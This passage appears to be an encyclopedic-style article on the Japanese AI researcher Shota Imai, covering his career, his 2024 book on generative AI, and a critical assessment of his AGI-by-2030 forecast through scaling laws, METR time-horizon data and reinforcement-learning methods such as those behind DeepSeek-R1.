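# Shota Imai on generative AI, its social effects and the path to AGI

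## Shota Imai's career, his 2024 book and his public role

Shota Imai (今井翔太, born in 1994) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher, company founder and author who explains AI to general readers, television viewers and government ministries. His best-known work is *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* ("How generative AI will change the world"), a popular introduction published in January 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code after training on large amounts of such data. Imai thinks bigger models and more computing power are leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects around 2030. He thinks reinforcement learning, his own specialty, is the last piece needed to reach it. He also expects AI to reshape office work, creative work and schooling as it advances towards AGI.

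Imai was a University of Tokyo researcher until the spring of 2024, and is still often described as one. He has run a company since then, and since 2025 he has also been a visiting professor at a different university.

### From competitive gaming to a company

Imai gives the fullest account of his career in *生成AIで世界はこう変わる*, a slide deck that he prepared for the Finance Ministry in June 2025 and named after his book. He comes from Kanazawa, in Ishikawa prefecture. Before AI he played video games competitively, and he says he reached seventh in the world in some of them. He doesn't name the games, which makes the ranking hard to check. He writes that playing at that level made him feel the limits of the human brain, which led him to AI. He gave a similar motive to Keitaro Ito (2024) in *生成AIによって未来の仕事はどう変わる？* ("How will generative AI change the jobs of the future?"), a careers feature that the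 publisher Recruit produced for schools. He said he wanted to use AI to create things that no human would think of.

Reinforcement learning is a natural field for someone with that history, because it trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward, and games provide a score and unlimited retries. Imai did his doctoral research in the Matsuo Lab, Yutaka Matsuo's AI group at the University of Tokyo's engineering school, and received his doctorate in March 2024. He worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning systems share one environment. He lists among his publications the Japanese translation of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, and the third edition of the official textbook for the G-Test (G検定), a Japanese qualification in AI literacy.

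In July 2024 he founded GenesisAI, where he is president and chief executive. In his talks to ministries, he gives the company's name and his title but does not say what it makes. He also has a post at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), a graduate university in his home prefecture. He was probably appointed after mid-February 2025, because the flyer for a talk he gave there on 14 February introduced him only as the head of GenesisAI (JAIST, 2025).

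The older label is understandable. Ito presented him as "University of Tokyo, Matsuo Lab" in an issue dated 1 April 2024, with a printed note that titles were current at the time of the interview, so the description was right then. Imai has also kept teaching at the university. He lists his deep reinforcement learning lectures in the Matsuo Lab's course as starting in 2020, with no end date, and he taught on a separate AI and management course there in 2025. The introduction to Forbes JAPAN's *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」*, a conversation between Imai and the novelist Toh EnJoe published on 6 November 2026, still places Imai, 32, at the forefront of academic AI research.

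Calling Imai a "University of Tokyo researcher" is misleading, because listeners will assume he is a salaried academic with no commercial stake in AI. He was open about this when he addressed an Education Ministry panel in August 2024, a month after founding his company. In *生成AIの現在地と未来及び教育への影響* ("Where generative AI stands, its future and its effect on education"), Imai (2024) told the panel that he was speaking as a researcher and not for his firm, and that he would keep the explanation even-handed because several people from leading AI developers were attending. Ten months later, in his Finance Ministry slides, he described his part in the Education Ministry's panel as that of "manager/researcher", which is probably the fairer summary.

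### The book

SB Creative published the book on 7 January 2024 in its SB Shinsho series. A *shinsho* is a small, cheap paperback that introduces general readers to one subject. Imai's has 256 pages and costs 990 yen. He received his doctorate two months after it came out.

Keita Takahashi (2025), in *生成AIとの付き合い方を考える* ("Thinking about how to live with generative AI"), describes Imai's book as covering both the technical and social sides of generative AI. Imai explains neural networks, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and diffusion models (which make an image by removing noise step by step) without difficult theory or mathematics. On the social side, he draws on recent academic surveys to discuss programming, customer service, art and medicine, and gives his outlook for humanity living with generative AI. He also discusses how people feel when they learn that an AI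 wrote the text they have just read, an idea Takahashi tries out on his own readers at the end of the review.

Imai's later slides repeat two technical themes from the book. The first is emergence, the sudden appearance of a new ability once a language model passes a certain size. In slides for the Education Ministry, he reused a figure on emergence from the book. The second is the scaling law, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, data and computing power. His slide on the scaling law cites both the book and the original research paper, so the book seems to have already contained the premise of his AGI forecast.

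The central thesis, put most plainly in the abstract of the JAIST talk that shared the book's title, is that generative AI is probably the greatest technological revolution in human history. The abstract also describes large economic gains from higher productivity and a fear of losing one's job to AI that is at last becoming realistic. The thesis is difficult to test because it comes with no yardstick for comparing AI with, say, electricity or the printing press. The narrower claims beneath it can be tested, including those about what AI will be able to do and by when, and which jobs it will affect.

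The one substantial notice of the book is favourable. Takahashi, of Nagoya University, wrote it for the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), a Japanese professional society, and found the book easy to read and technically accurate throughout. Takahashi recommends it both to people with almost no background and to those who know a little and want to study further. Because Takahashi is an academic writing for an engineering society, the praise for accuracy is good evidence that the book's explanations are sound. The notice provides almost no evidence about Imai's forecasts, however, because it is a reading recommendation, partly aimed at students who may be wondering whether they still need to study, and it neither objects to any of his predictions nor compares the book with others.

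Imai says his 2024 book has sold 100,000 copies and calls it the best-selling book at the University of Tokyo. JAIST made a narrower claim, that it was the most-read book at the university at the start of 2024, and added that it had ranked first on Amazon, without giving a date or category. Neither names the bookshop or list behind the university claim. A few weeks as the top seller in a campus shop would be enough to explain JAIST's version, and Imai's broader one may well have grown out of it.

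Imai has used the title "How generative AI will change the world" for the book, the JAIST talk and the Finance Ministry deck, but the contents have changed a lot between them. Many of the ministry deck's 30 slides cover OpenAI's o1 model (September 2024), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Google DeepMind's research system AlphaEvolve (May 2025), none of which existed when the book came out. A claim quoted from "How generative AI will change the world" could therefore date from before or after the reasoning models that changed his argument.

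### The terms he uses

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program. Imai sees generative AI on its own as limited because it produces something in reply to an instruction and then stops.

An AI agent goes further by using tools and taking many steps by itself to finish a task. Imai's wording has shifted a little. In August 2024 he used the term for a family of methods in which generative AI uses tools to reach goals autonomously or to reason better. By June 2025 he described agents as systems with generative AI at the core that use outside tools to do complex work, such as operating a computer, conducting research and developing software.

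AGI, in Imai's usage, is AI that can do everything a human can do. That is a demanding standard, and other people in the same Japanese debate set lower ones. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), gives three definitions:

- AI that can handle a variety of tasks as a person does, which Inoue treats as the general meaning
- AI that can produce roughly half of the value that humanity now creates through economic activity, which Inoue attributes to OpenAI
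- AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a personal computer, which is Inoue's own

Inoue's definition differs from Imai's mainly in not requiring physical ability. An AI that could do any office job but couldn't carry a box upstairs would meet Inoue's definition and fail Imai's. Imai expects robots to lag behind office software, so the choice of definition could move the arrival of AGI by years. He isn't always careful about these distinctions. His slide of famous people's predictions for AGI lists several researchers' timelines beside a date from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is a higher bar.

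Alignment normally means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Imai describes it more narrowly in the same deck, as adjusting a model's output so that it is ethical.

### How he reaches the public

Imai posts on X as @ImAI_Eruel. Besides the University of Tokyo courses, he lists an AI seminar for students of Japan's technical colleges from 2020 to 2022 and lectures at Nagoya University, the University of Electro-Communications and JAIST. He estimates that he has helped teach AI to more than 10,000 people. He also contributed to the government's 2024 white paper on information and communications and to the March 2025 issue of the science magazine *Newton*.

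His dated appearances run from literary conversations to a parliamentary hearing.

| Date | Occasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Conversation with Rie Kudan, a novelist who won the Akutagawa Prize | Imai's own list |
| May 2024 | Nippon TV's *カズレーザーと学ぶ。* ("Learning with Kazlaser") | Imai's own list |
| June 2024 | Conversation with Takeshi Okada, former coach of Japan's football team, at a corporate event in Tokyo | Imai's own list |
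| August 2024 | Education Ministry panel on generative AI in primary and secondary schools | Imai's slides |
| January 2025 | Television programme on DeepSeek, on the day Nvidia's share price collapsed | Imai's own list |
| February 2025 | Public lecture and panel discussion at JAIST | JAIST's flyer |
| April 2025 | Witness in the Diet, Japan's parliament, on a bill concerning the chipmaker Rapidus | Imai's own list |
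| June 2025 | Finance Ministry talk | Imai's slides |
| November 2026 | Conversation with Toh EnJoe, who wrote for the television anime *The Ghost in the Shell* | Forbes JAPAN |

Imai's own slides are strong evidence of what he argues, because he wrote them and the ministries host them. Official minutes, where they exist, are better because they include the qualifications he adds aloud and his answers to questions. The minutes are the authoritative record of the Diet hearing, since Imai gives only the month and the bill. Programme summaries are weaker than slides because an editor has selected and shortened what he said. Reposts on X are weaker still because they often omit the date, which matters a great deal with Imai, who counts two of the three five-year forecasts he made in August 2024 as nearly fulfilled within about a month.

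The same slides are much less reliable about other people's work. In his Finance Ministry slides, Imai lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun twice on one slide, the second time as a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, a description that fits Yoshua Bengio. In his Education Ministry slides, he credits the small open model Gemma 2 to OpenAI on one slide and to Google, its actual maker, on the next. Neither slip affects an argument, but they are a reason to check any figure he quotes against the original source.

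Imai also adapts his arguments to his audience. He documented his claims more closely for the Education Ministry. When he told its panel that the best models had the knowledge of a university student in every field, he explained that he meant scores in the high 80s, in per cent, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of undergraduate subjects on which human experts score 89.8. He also gave 1 August 2024 as the cut-off for the research he used. At the Finance Ministry he relied more on the testimony of people who had worked at AI companies, and argued that they were credible. He listed the physics degrees of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and his research at Stanford's medical school, and contrasted him with executives who have only fame and money. He argued that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has no reason to oversell the company now that he has left.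 Amodei's training makes him better informed than most executives, but he also runs a company that sells AI, which Imai doesn't mention as a reason for caution.

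## Scaling and his forecast of AGI around 2030

AI improves when developers give it more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Imai expects this trend to continue and thinks AGI may appear around 2030 as a result. He makes this argument in MAFF's *農山漁村 x AIに関わる 2026年のAI研究重要トピック* (2026), a slide deck on the agriculture ministry's website whose title means "Key AI research topics of 2026 for farming, mountain and fishing villages". The deck doesn't name its author and mentions "Imai" only once, as predicting a trend, but it is almost certainly his. MAFF's *新結合で拓く地域の活性化と農山漁村の未来*, the flyer for a ministry symposium on Friday 13 March, lists him among the AI speakers, and 13 March is a Friday in 2026. Several of the deck's slides also repeat his Finance Ministry talk.

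The weak point in the forecast is the step from "AI keeps improving" to "AI can do everything a human can". The scaling law supports only the first claim, and only for one kind of improvement.

### What the scaling law measures

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the law that Imai cites in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, the loss depended on the size of the model:

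L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it by about 5%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076) times as many parameters, or roughly 9,000 times. The exponent for computing power is about 0.05 when developers use it efficiently, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

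Imai tells ministries that performance rises "without limit" (無限に) under this law. That is a fair reading of the formula, in which the loss keeps falling towards zero. But Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to level off, because text is never perfectly predictable. Tom Henighan and colleagues then extended the law to images and video, in a paper that Imai cites in his August 2024 slides, and their formula includes a minimum loss.

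In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor for text by fitting a formula to several hundred training runs. For their own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. On those figures, scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most about 13%. The researchers also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data, and that model size and data should grow together.

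The floor on loss doesn't rule out Imai's forecast, because a model could gain a great deal of ability from the last few per cent of improvement. Predicting the last line of a proof, for example, may require following the whole proof, yet getting such lines right barely changes a model's average loss. But the scaling law can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows what loss corresponds to doing everything a human can.

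Imai is more careful about cost. He says performance may depend on how much money a developer can pay, but also that the model size needed for a given level of performance halves every three months. His example is Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which ranks slightly above the original GPT-4 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. He puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that comes from leaks, not from OpenAI. If that figure is right, the size fell 450-fold in the two years between the models, or by half every 2.7 months, which fits his claim. However, Arena votes measure which answers people like, and users can like a small model's answers even if it stores much less knowledge.

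He has also changed what he means by scaling. In June 2025, a few slides after the phrase "without limit", Imai told the Finance Ministry that larger training runs alone might not solve problems that need reasoning, and he listed the slowdown in training-time scaling as one of Japan's reasons for hope. By then his idea of scaling included inference-time scaling, in which a trained model computes for longer before it replies, and he had turned to reinforcement learning for the rest. If "scaling" covers every way of spending more on computing, the trend is much more likely to continue, but it is harder to say what would count as its end.

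### The forecasts of August 2024

Imai gave the Education Ministry's panel three forecasts for the next five years or so:

- AI surpasses humans in almost all white-collar abilities, and language models know as much as a person with a doctorate in every field.
- AI can do a considerable part of physical labour.
- Projects on automated research begin, and a considerable part of the work becomes automatable in fields that need only a computer, such as computer science and mathematics.

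He added that it isn't very honest for a researcher to state forecasts more than five years out, since almost nobody in 2020 would have foreseen the generative AI boom three years later.

At the Finance Ministry the following June, he said that the white-collar and research forecasts had nearly come true within about a month. He cited OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, for the white-collar forecast and rated it above people with doctorates. For the research forecast, he cited The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released six days after the panel met. The system proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper.

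Imai's conclusion about white-collar work depends on a reworded forecast, which says that AI will reach the level of a person with a doctorate but no longer says that it will surpass humans in almost all abilities. Even this weaker version went further than the evidence. Imai had been measuring graduate-level ability with GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which specialists score 65% in their own field. OpenAI reported that o1 beat the experts on a version of that test, but cautioned that this did not make it more capable than someone with a doctorate in all respects. GPQA also covers only three sciences, and answering exam questions is a small part of most office jobs.

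His judgment of The AI Scientist was also premature. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently in early 2025 and found that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system labelled well-known ideas as new, and some of its papers contained invented results and placeholder text. Beel and his colleagues were still impressed that it could produce a whole paper for $6 to $15. The AI-written paper that Imai says a top AI conference accepted came from a later version of the system. It was accepted by a workshop at the conference, where the bar is lower, and Sakana withdrew it by prior arrangement. In August 2024 automated research had started, as Imai forecast, but it was not close to automating most of the work.

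By late 2026 the research forecast has come true, nearly three years before its deadline. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public model of that name, released in September, had already helped to solve long-standing open problems by its launch. Within days OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it, but the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny that month, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In computer science the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and studied AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*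 (2026), capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

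The white-collar forecast is about half true. Models now have the knowledge, but they haven't reached the point of surpassing people at almost all office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on real tasks from the group, and none met its standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to either task. The forecast's deadline is August 2029, and the best model is now borderline on the evaluation-design task, where every model was clearly below the bar a year ago.

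### Robots and world models

In June 2025 Imai called the forecast about physical labour a little harder than the others, though he noted considerable progress during 2024. He has never said that it came true early. In the agriculture ministry slides he is more cautious about physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, than he is about software. He calls talk of a "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI a clear exaggeration, and he thinks it will be some time before ordinary people own the hardware. He warns against being misled by acrobatic demonstrations, because dexterity in small everyday movements is what counts. He reports that many people, including American engineers, expect China to get there first. Even so, he thinks researchers will probably solve most of the technical problems within one to three years, or between 2027 and 2029.

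His optimism comes from advances in video generation, which he thinks have made world models practical. A world model is an AI model that predicts what will happen in the real world after a given action. In 2024 he wrote that robots struggled to skip or use chopsticks, and that researchers disagreed about whether the cause was a shortage of training data or the structure of today's neural networks. World models could help with the shortage by generating scenes of rooms and traffic in which robots and driverless cars can practise. Imai expects them to be the next mainstream technology after agents.

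He supports this with an experiment on a video generator. With a meadow as the background, an iron ball landed before a feather and made a sound, but in outer space the two fell together in silence. Imai concludes that the model understands the physics without being taught it. He may be right, but the model may instead have learned what clips of this experiment look like. It is a common classroom demonstration, and film of an astronaut dropping a hammer and a feather on the Moon has circulated since 1971. A better test would use situations that nobody has filmed, which are also the ones where a robot most needs help.

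The forecast is still open on physical labour. Driverless taxis already do one physical job commercially, but a considerable part of physical labour would have to include jobs such as care work, building and farm work.

### His rule about researchers' dates

Imai told the Finance Ministry that AI researchers' predictions almost always come true, and sooner than the researchers expect. He advises treating a forecast of ten years as three. He makes few exceptions, mainly for human-like movement in real robots, and he asked his audience to assume that his own predictions would also come true sooner than he said.

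He gives several examples, including two that support the rule. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that AI able to understand the content of images was at least 20 years away, but systems could partly do this in 2015. Imai's teacher, whom he calls "M", expected AI to understand language around 2025, but ChatGPT arrived in 2022.

The other examples don't really support Imai's point. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, predicted that AI would pass the Turing test *by* 2029. Imai thinks it effectively did so in 2024, in which case Kurzweil was right. Max Tegmark, also of MIT, listed teaching, nursing, medicine, law and art among the careers that were relatively safe from automation. Imai objects that more than half of Tegmark's list became the jobs most affected by generative AI. But a job can be heavily affected without being automated, and if Tegmark was wrong, it was about which jobs machines would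 reach first, which Imai says researchers get right.

AI has often taken longer than predicted. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997 for one to beat the champion. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. There is also an example from the deep learning era, to which Imai could argue his rule mainly applies. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whom Imai calls the summit of AI research, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them.

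Anyone collecting such examples during a period of fast progress will also get a biased sample, made up mostly of predictions that came true early. A prediction for 2035 that comes true in 2026 counts as early immediately, but one that will come true in 2050 doesn't count as late until 2035 has passed.

The rule has nonetheless done well on recent software forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) forecast in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative, even though she follows these measurements closely and now works at METR, which makes them.

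If Imai's rule applied to his own forecast, AGI would arrive a little over one year after his March 2026 talk instead of about four, which moves the date from around 2030 to the first half of 2027. This date is only arithmetic on his rule, and Imai doesn't give it himself. But a forecaster who knows that his predicted dates are always too late should make them earlier until they no longer are. Either 2030 already includes that correction, and his audience shouldn't apply it again, or 2030 isn't his real estimate.

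### Month-long tasks

Imai's most precise claim is that sometime between 2028 and 2031, AI may become able to automate complex tasks that take a person a month. He takes this from METR's measurements of time horizons, a method that *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

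In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month after 52 months, in mid-2029, near the middle of Imai's range.

Progress has since been much faster. On the old trend, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new set of longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now manage tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Two more doublings from 40 hours would bring it to about a working month.

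| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Mid-2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | Early 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |

On METR's measure, Imai's range looks too late, as expected from his rule. Even if progress slowed to its earlier pace now, models would be able to complete month-long tasks by the very start of that range.

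The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain, however. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Because growth is so fast, an error of that size would move the mid-2027 date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little added ability to progress from one to the other. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each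 doubling of task length, so his result casts more doubt on the earlier trend than on the extrapolation from here.

The bigger problem is the inference Imai draws from the number. He lists the automation of most of a company's office and management work alongside month-long tasks, and METR warns against that inference. A horizon is the length of task that an AI completes about half the time, measured on well-defined, self-contained tasks that a program can score. It compares the AI with a newcomer to the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

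Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference from figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, about 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. If the horizon started at 16 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of real work in mid-2029, which matches Imai's forecast. Naam thinks even that is too fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's. His figures use a stricter success rate and leave out Anthropic, which has published less, so the true gap may be smaller. But they are more relevant than METR's chart for forecasting office automation.

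### Whether AGI has already arrived

Imai's forecast of 2030 was at the early end of expert opinion in 2025. On the slide of predictions he showed the Finance Ministry, Hinton gave 5 to 20 years, and Yoshua Bengio (under LeCun's name) gave a few years to ten. LeCun himself gave a similar range but doubted that the design of today's language models would be enough, which directly challenges Imai's argument from scaling. By 2026 Imai's date was fairly ordinary. Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and had begun to think 2029 possible.

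Others thought AGI had already arrived, years ahead of Imai's forecast. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, and neither offered a definition of AGI or a test for it. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, replied that no generally accepted test exists and compared Astra with the many that researchers have proposed. Astra did extremely well on some of them, including ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments for itself. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps. The test's makers had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Other proposed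 tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, require a body.

Much of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to promote the term, thinks that Astra only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

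By Imai's definition, AGI has not arrived, and Huang and Brockman are wrong. Astra can't do most physical work, and its successor fell short of an ordinary employee's standard in Epoch AI's test. Because his definition includes physical work, 2030 is also a harder target than his scaling argument implies. Robotics is the one area where he admits that progress has not come sooner than researchers predicted.

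## Reinforcement learning as the last piece, and his remarks on alignment and risk

Imai made his case for reinforcement learning to the Finance Ministry in June 2025, on a slide headed "the last piece towards AGI". He has turned out to be right that reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning. The evidence that it is the last piece is much weaker, because it works best where a program can check the answer. He has said little about its risks.

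### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a rational agent as one that maximises its expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

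G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The advantage of an action in a given state is its expected return minus the average return from that state. If the advantage is positive, the agent should choose the action more often.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, Imai's specialty, the next state depends on what all the agents do. The agents may share a goal, compete or do some of both. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Each agent usually sees only part of the environment, and a reward for the whole team doesn't show which member earned it. The other agents are also learning, so a policy that once worked may stop working as they change their behavior.

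Imai, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Model Mediator in Dynamic Multi-Agent Environment*, studied teams of agents that train with information about the whole environment but then have to act on what each member can see. They noted that such methods need a lot of practice even to match very simple hand-written rules. To reduce the practice needed in the real environment, they used a learned model of it. Such a model is difficult to learn when the number of agents and what each can see keep changing, so they combined global and local prediction models through a component they called a model mediator. On combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, their agents learned an effective policy with fewer interactions with the environment.

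This research and his work on the team translation of Sutton and Barto's textbook make him well qualified to explain reinforcement learning. They provide less evidence about whether the method will turn language models into AGI, since the 2023 paper is about controlling units in a game. The paper does show that he knows the method needs a lot of practice, a weakness he left out of his ministry slides.

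### From adjusting answers to raising ability

Reinforcement learning first became important to chatbots through RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If it scores the answers r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is about 73%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

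In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at doing what users asked, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

Imai describes this as the original role of reinforcement learning in the generative AI boom. He argues that developers then used it to raise the model's core ability, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Training on labelled examples or raw text (supervised and self-supervised learning) had not produced reasoning or long-term planning in complex tasks. Large-scale reinforcement learning did, and he thinks it may automate most human work. He quotes David Silver of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, as saying that good human data has run out and that reinforcement learning is the approach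 that can keep scaling. Silver, like Imai, had made his career in reinforcement learning, so his enthusiasm is not independent evidence.

OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing before each reply. The second effect is inference-time scaling, which Imai says raises performance "without limit". By OpenAI's figures, o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, with one attempt at each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. That 19-point gain over a single attempt took about a thousand times as much computing. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025) also built tasks, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details, on which models became less accurate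 as they reasoned for longer.

Imai also exaggerated what the new models could do in mathematics at the time. He said they could solve many of the problems in a set written by Fields Medal winners. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the set, called FrontierMath, and OpenAI's o3 had solved about a quarter of it in the company's own test. Later models have done far better.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

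OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers started from a base model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. The language model is the policy, the state is the question plus the text generated so far, and each action is the next word fragment. The main reward comes at the end and depends on whether the final answer is correct.

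The model writes several answers to each question, and the training algorithm scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm makes every word fragment of the right answer a little more probable and every word fragment of the wrong answers a little less probable, within a limit on the size of each update. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

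DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, without showing it how to solve problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem, and reached 86.7% by majority vote. Its answers also grew from hundreds of word fragments to thousands, although the training did not reward length.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning, but it doesn't show that supervised learning can't. DeepSeek's researchers also trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, to imitate solutions from the full R1. It scored 72.6% on the same exam, compared with 47.0% when they trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Imai's point still mostly holds, because R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning before it generated the solutions.

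The shift from RLHF to reinforcement learning for ability was also less sharp than his account implies. DeepSeek used both to train R1, with reward models of human preferences in the final stage.

### Whether it creates new reasoning

One critic of Imai's August 2024 talk denied that AI could create new knowledge at all. In a written comment for the next meeting of the Education Ministry's panel, MEXT's *第2回までの議論についてのコメント* (2024) ("Comments on the discussion up to the second meeting"), the critic argued that AI can't find problems for itself or connect distant fields through a flash of insight. The critic also cited elementary errors, such as failing to tell whether a half or a third is larger. The arithmetic example is now out of date, and AI has since helped to solve open problems in mathematics. The two sides disagreed less about finding problems than it seemed, because Imai had told the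 same panel that this would be the human role.

Researchers have since asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning or makes it more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when only a few attempts were allowed, but with enough attempts the original models overtook them.

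If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 60% greatly helps a user who asks only once, but the base model could already solve the problem. Training can even remove an ability if it makes a rare but correct approach rarer.

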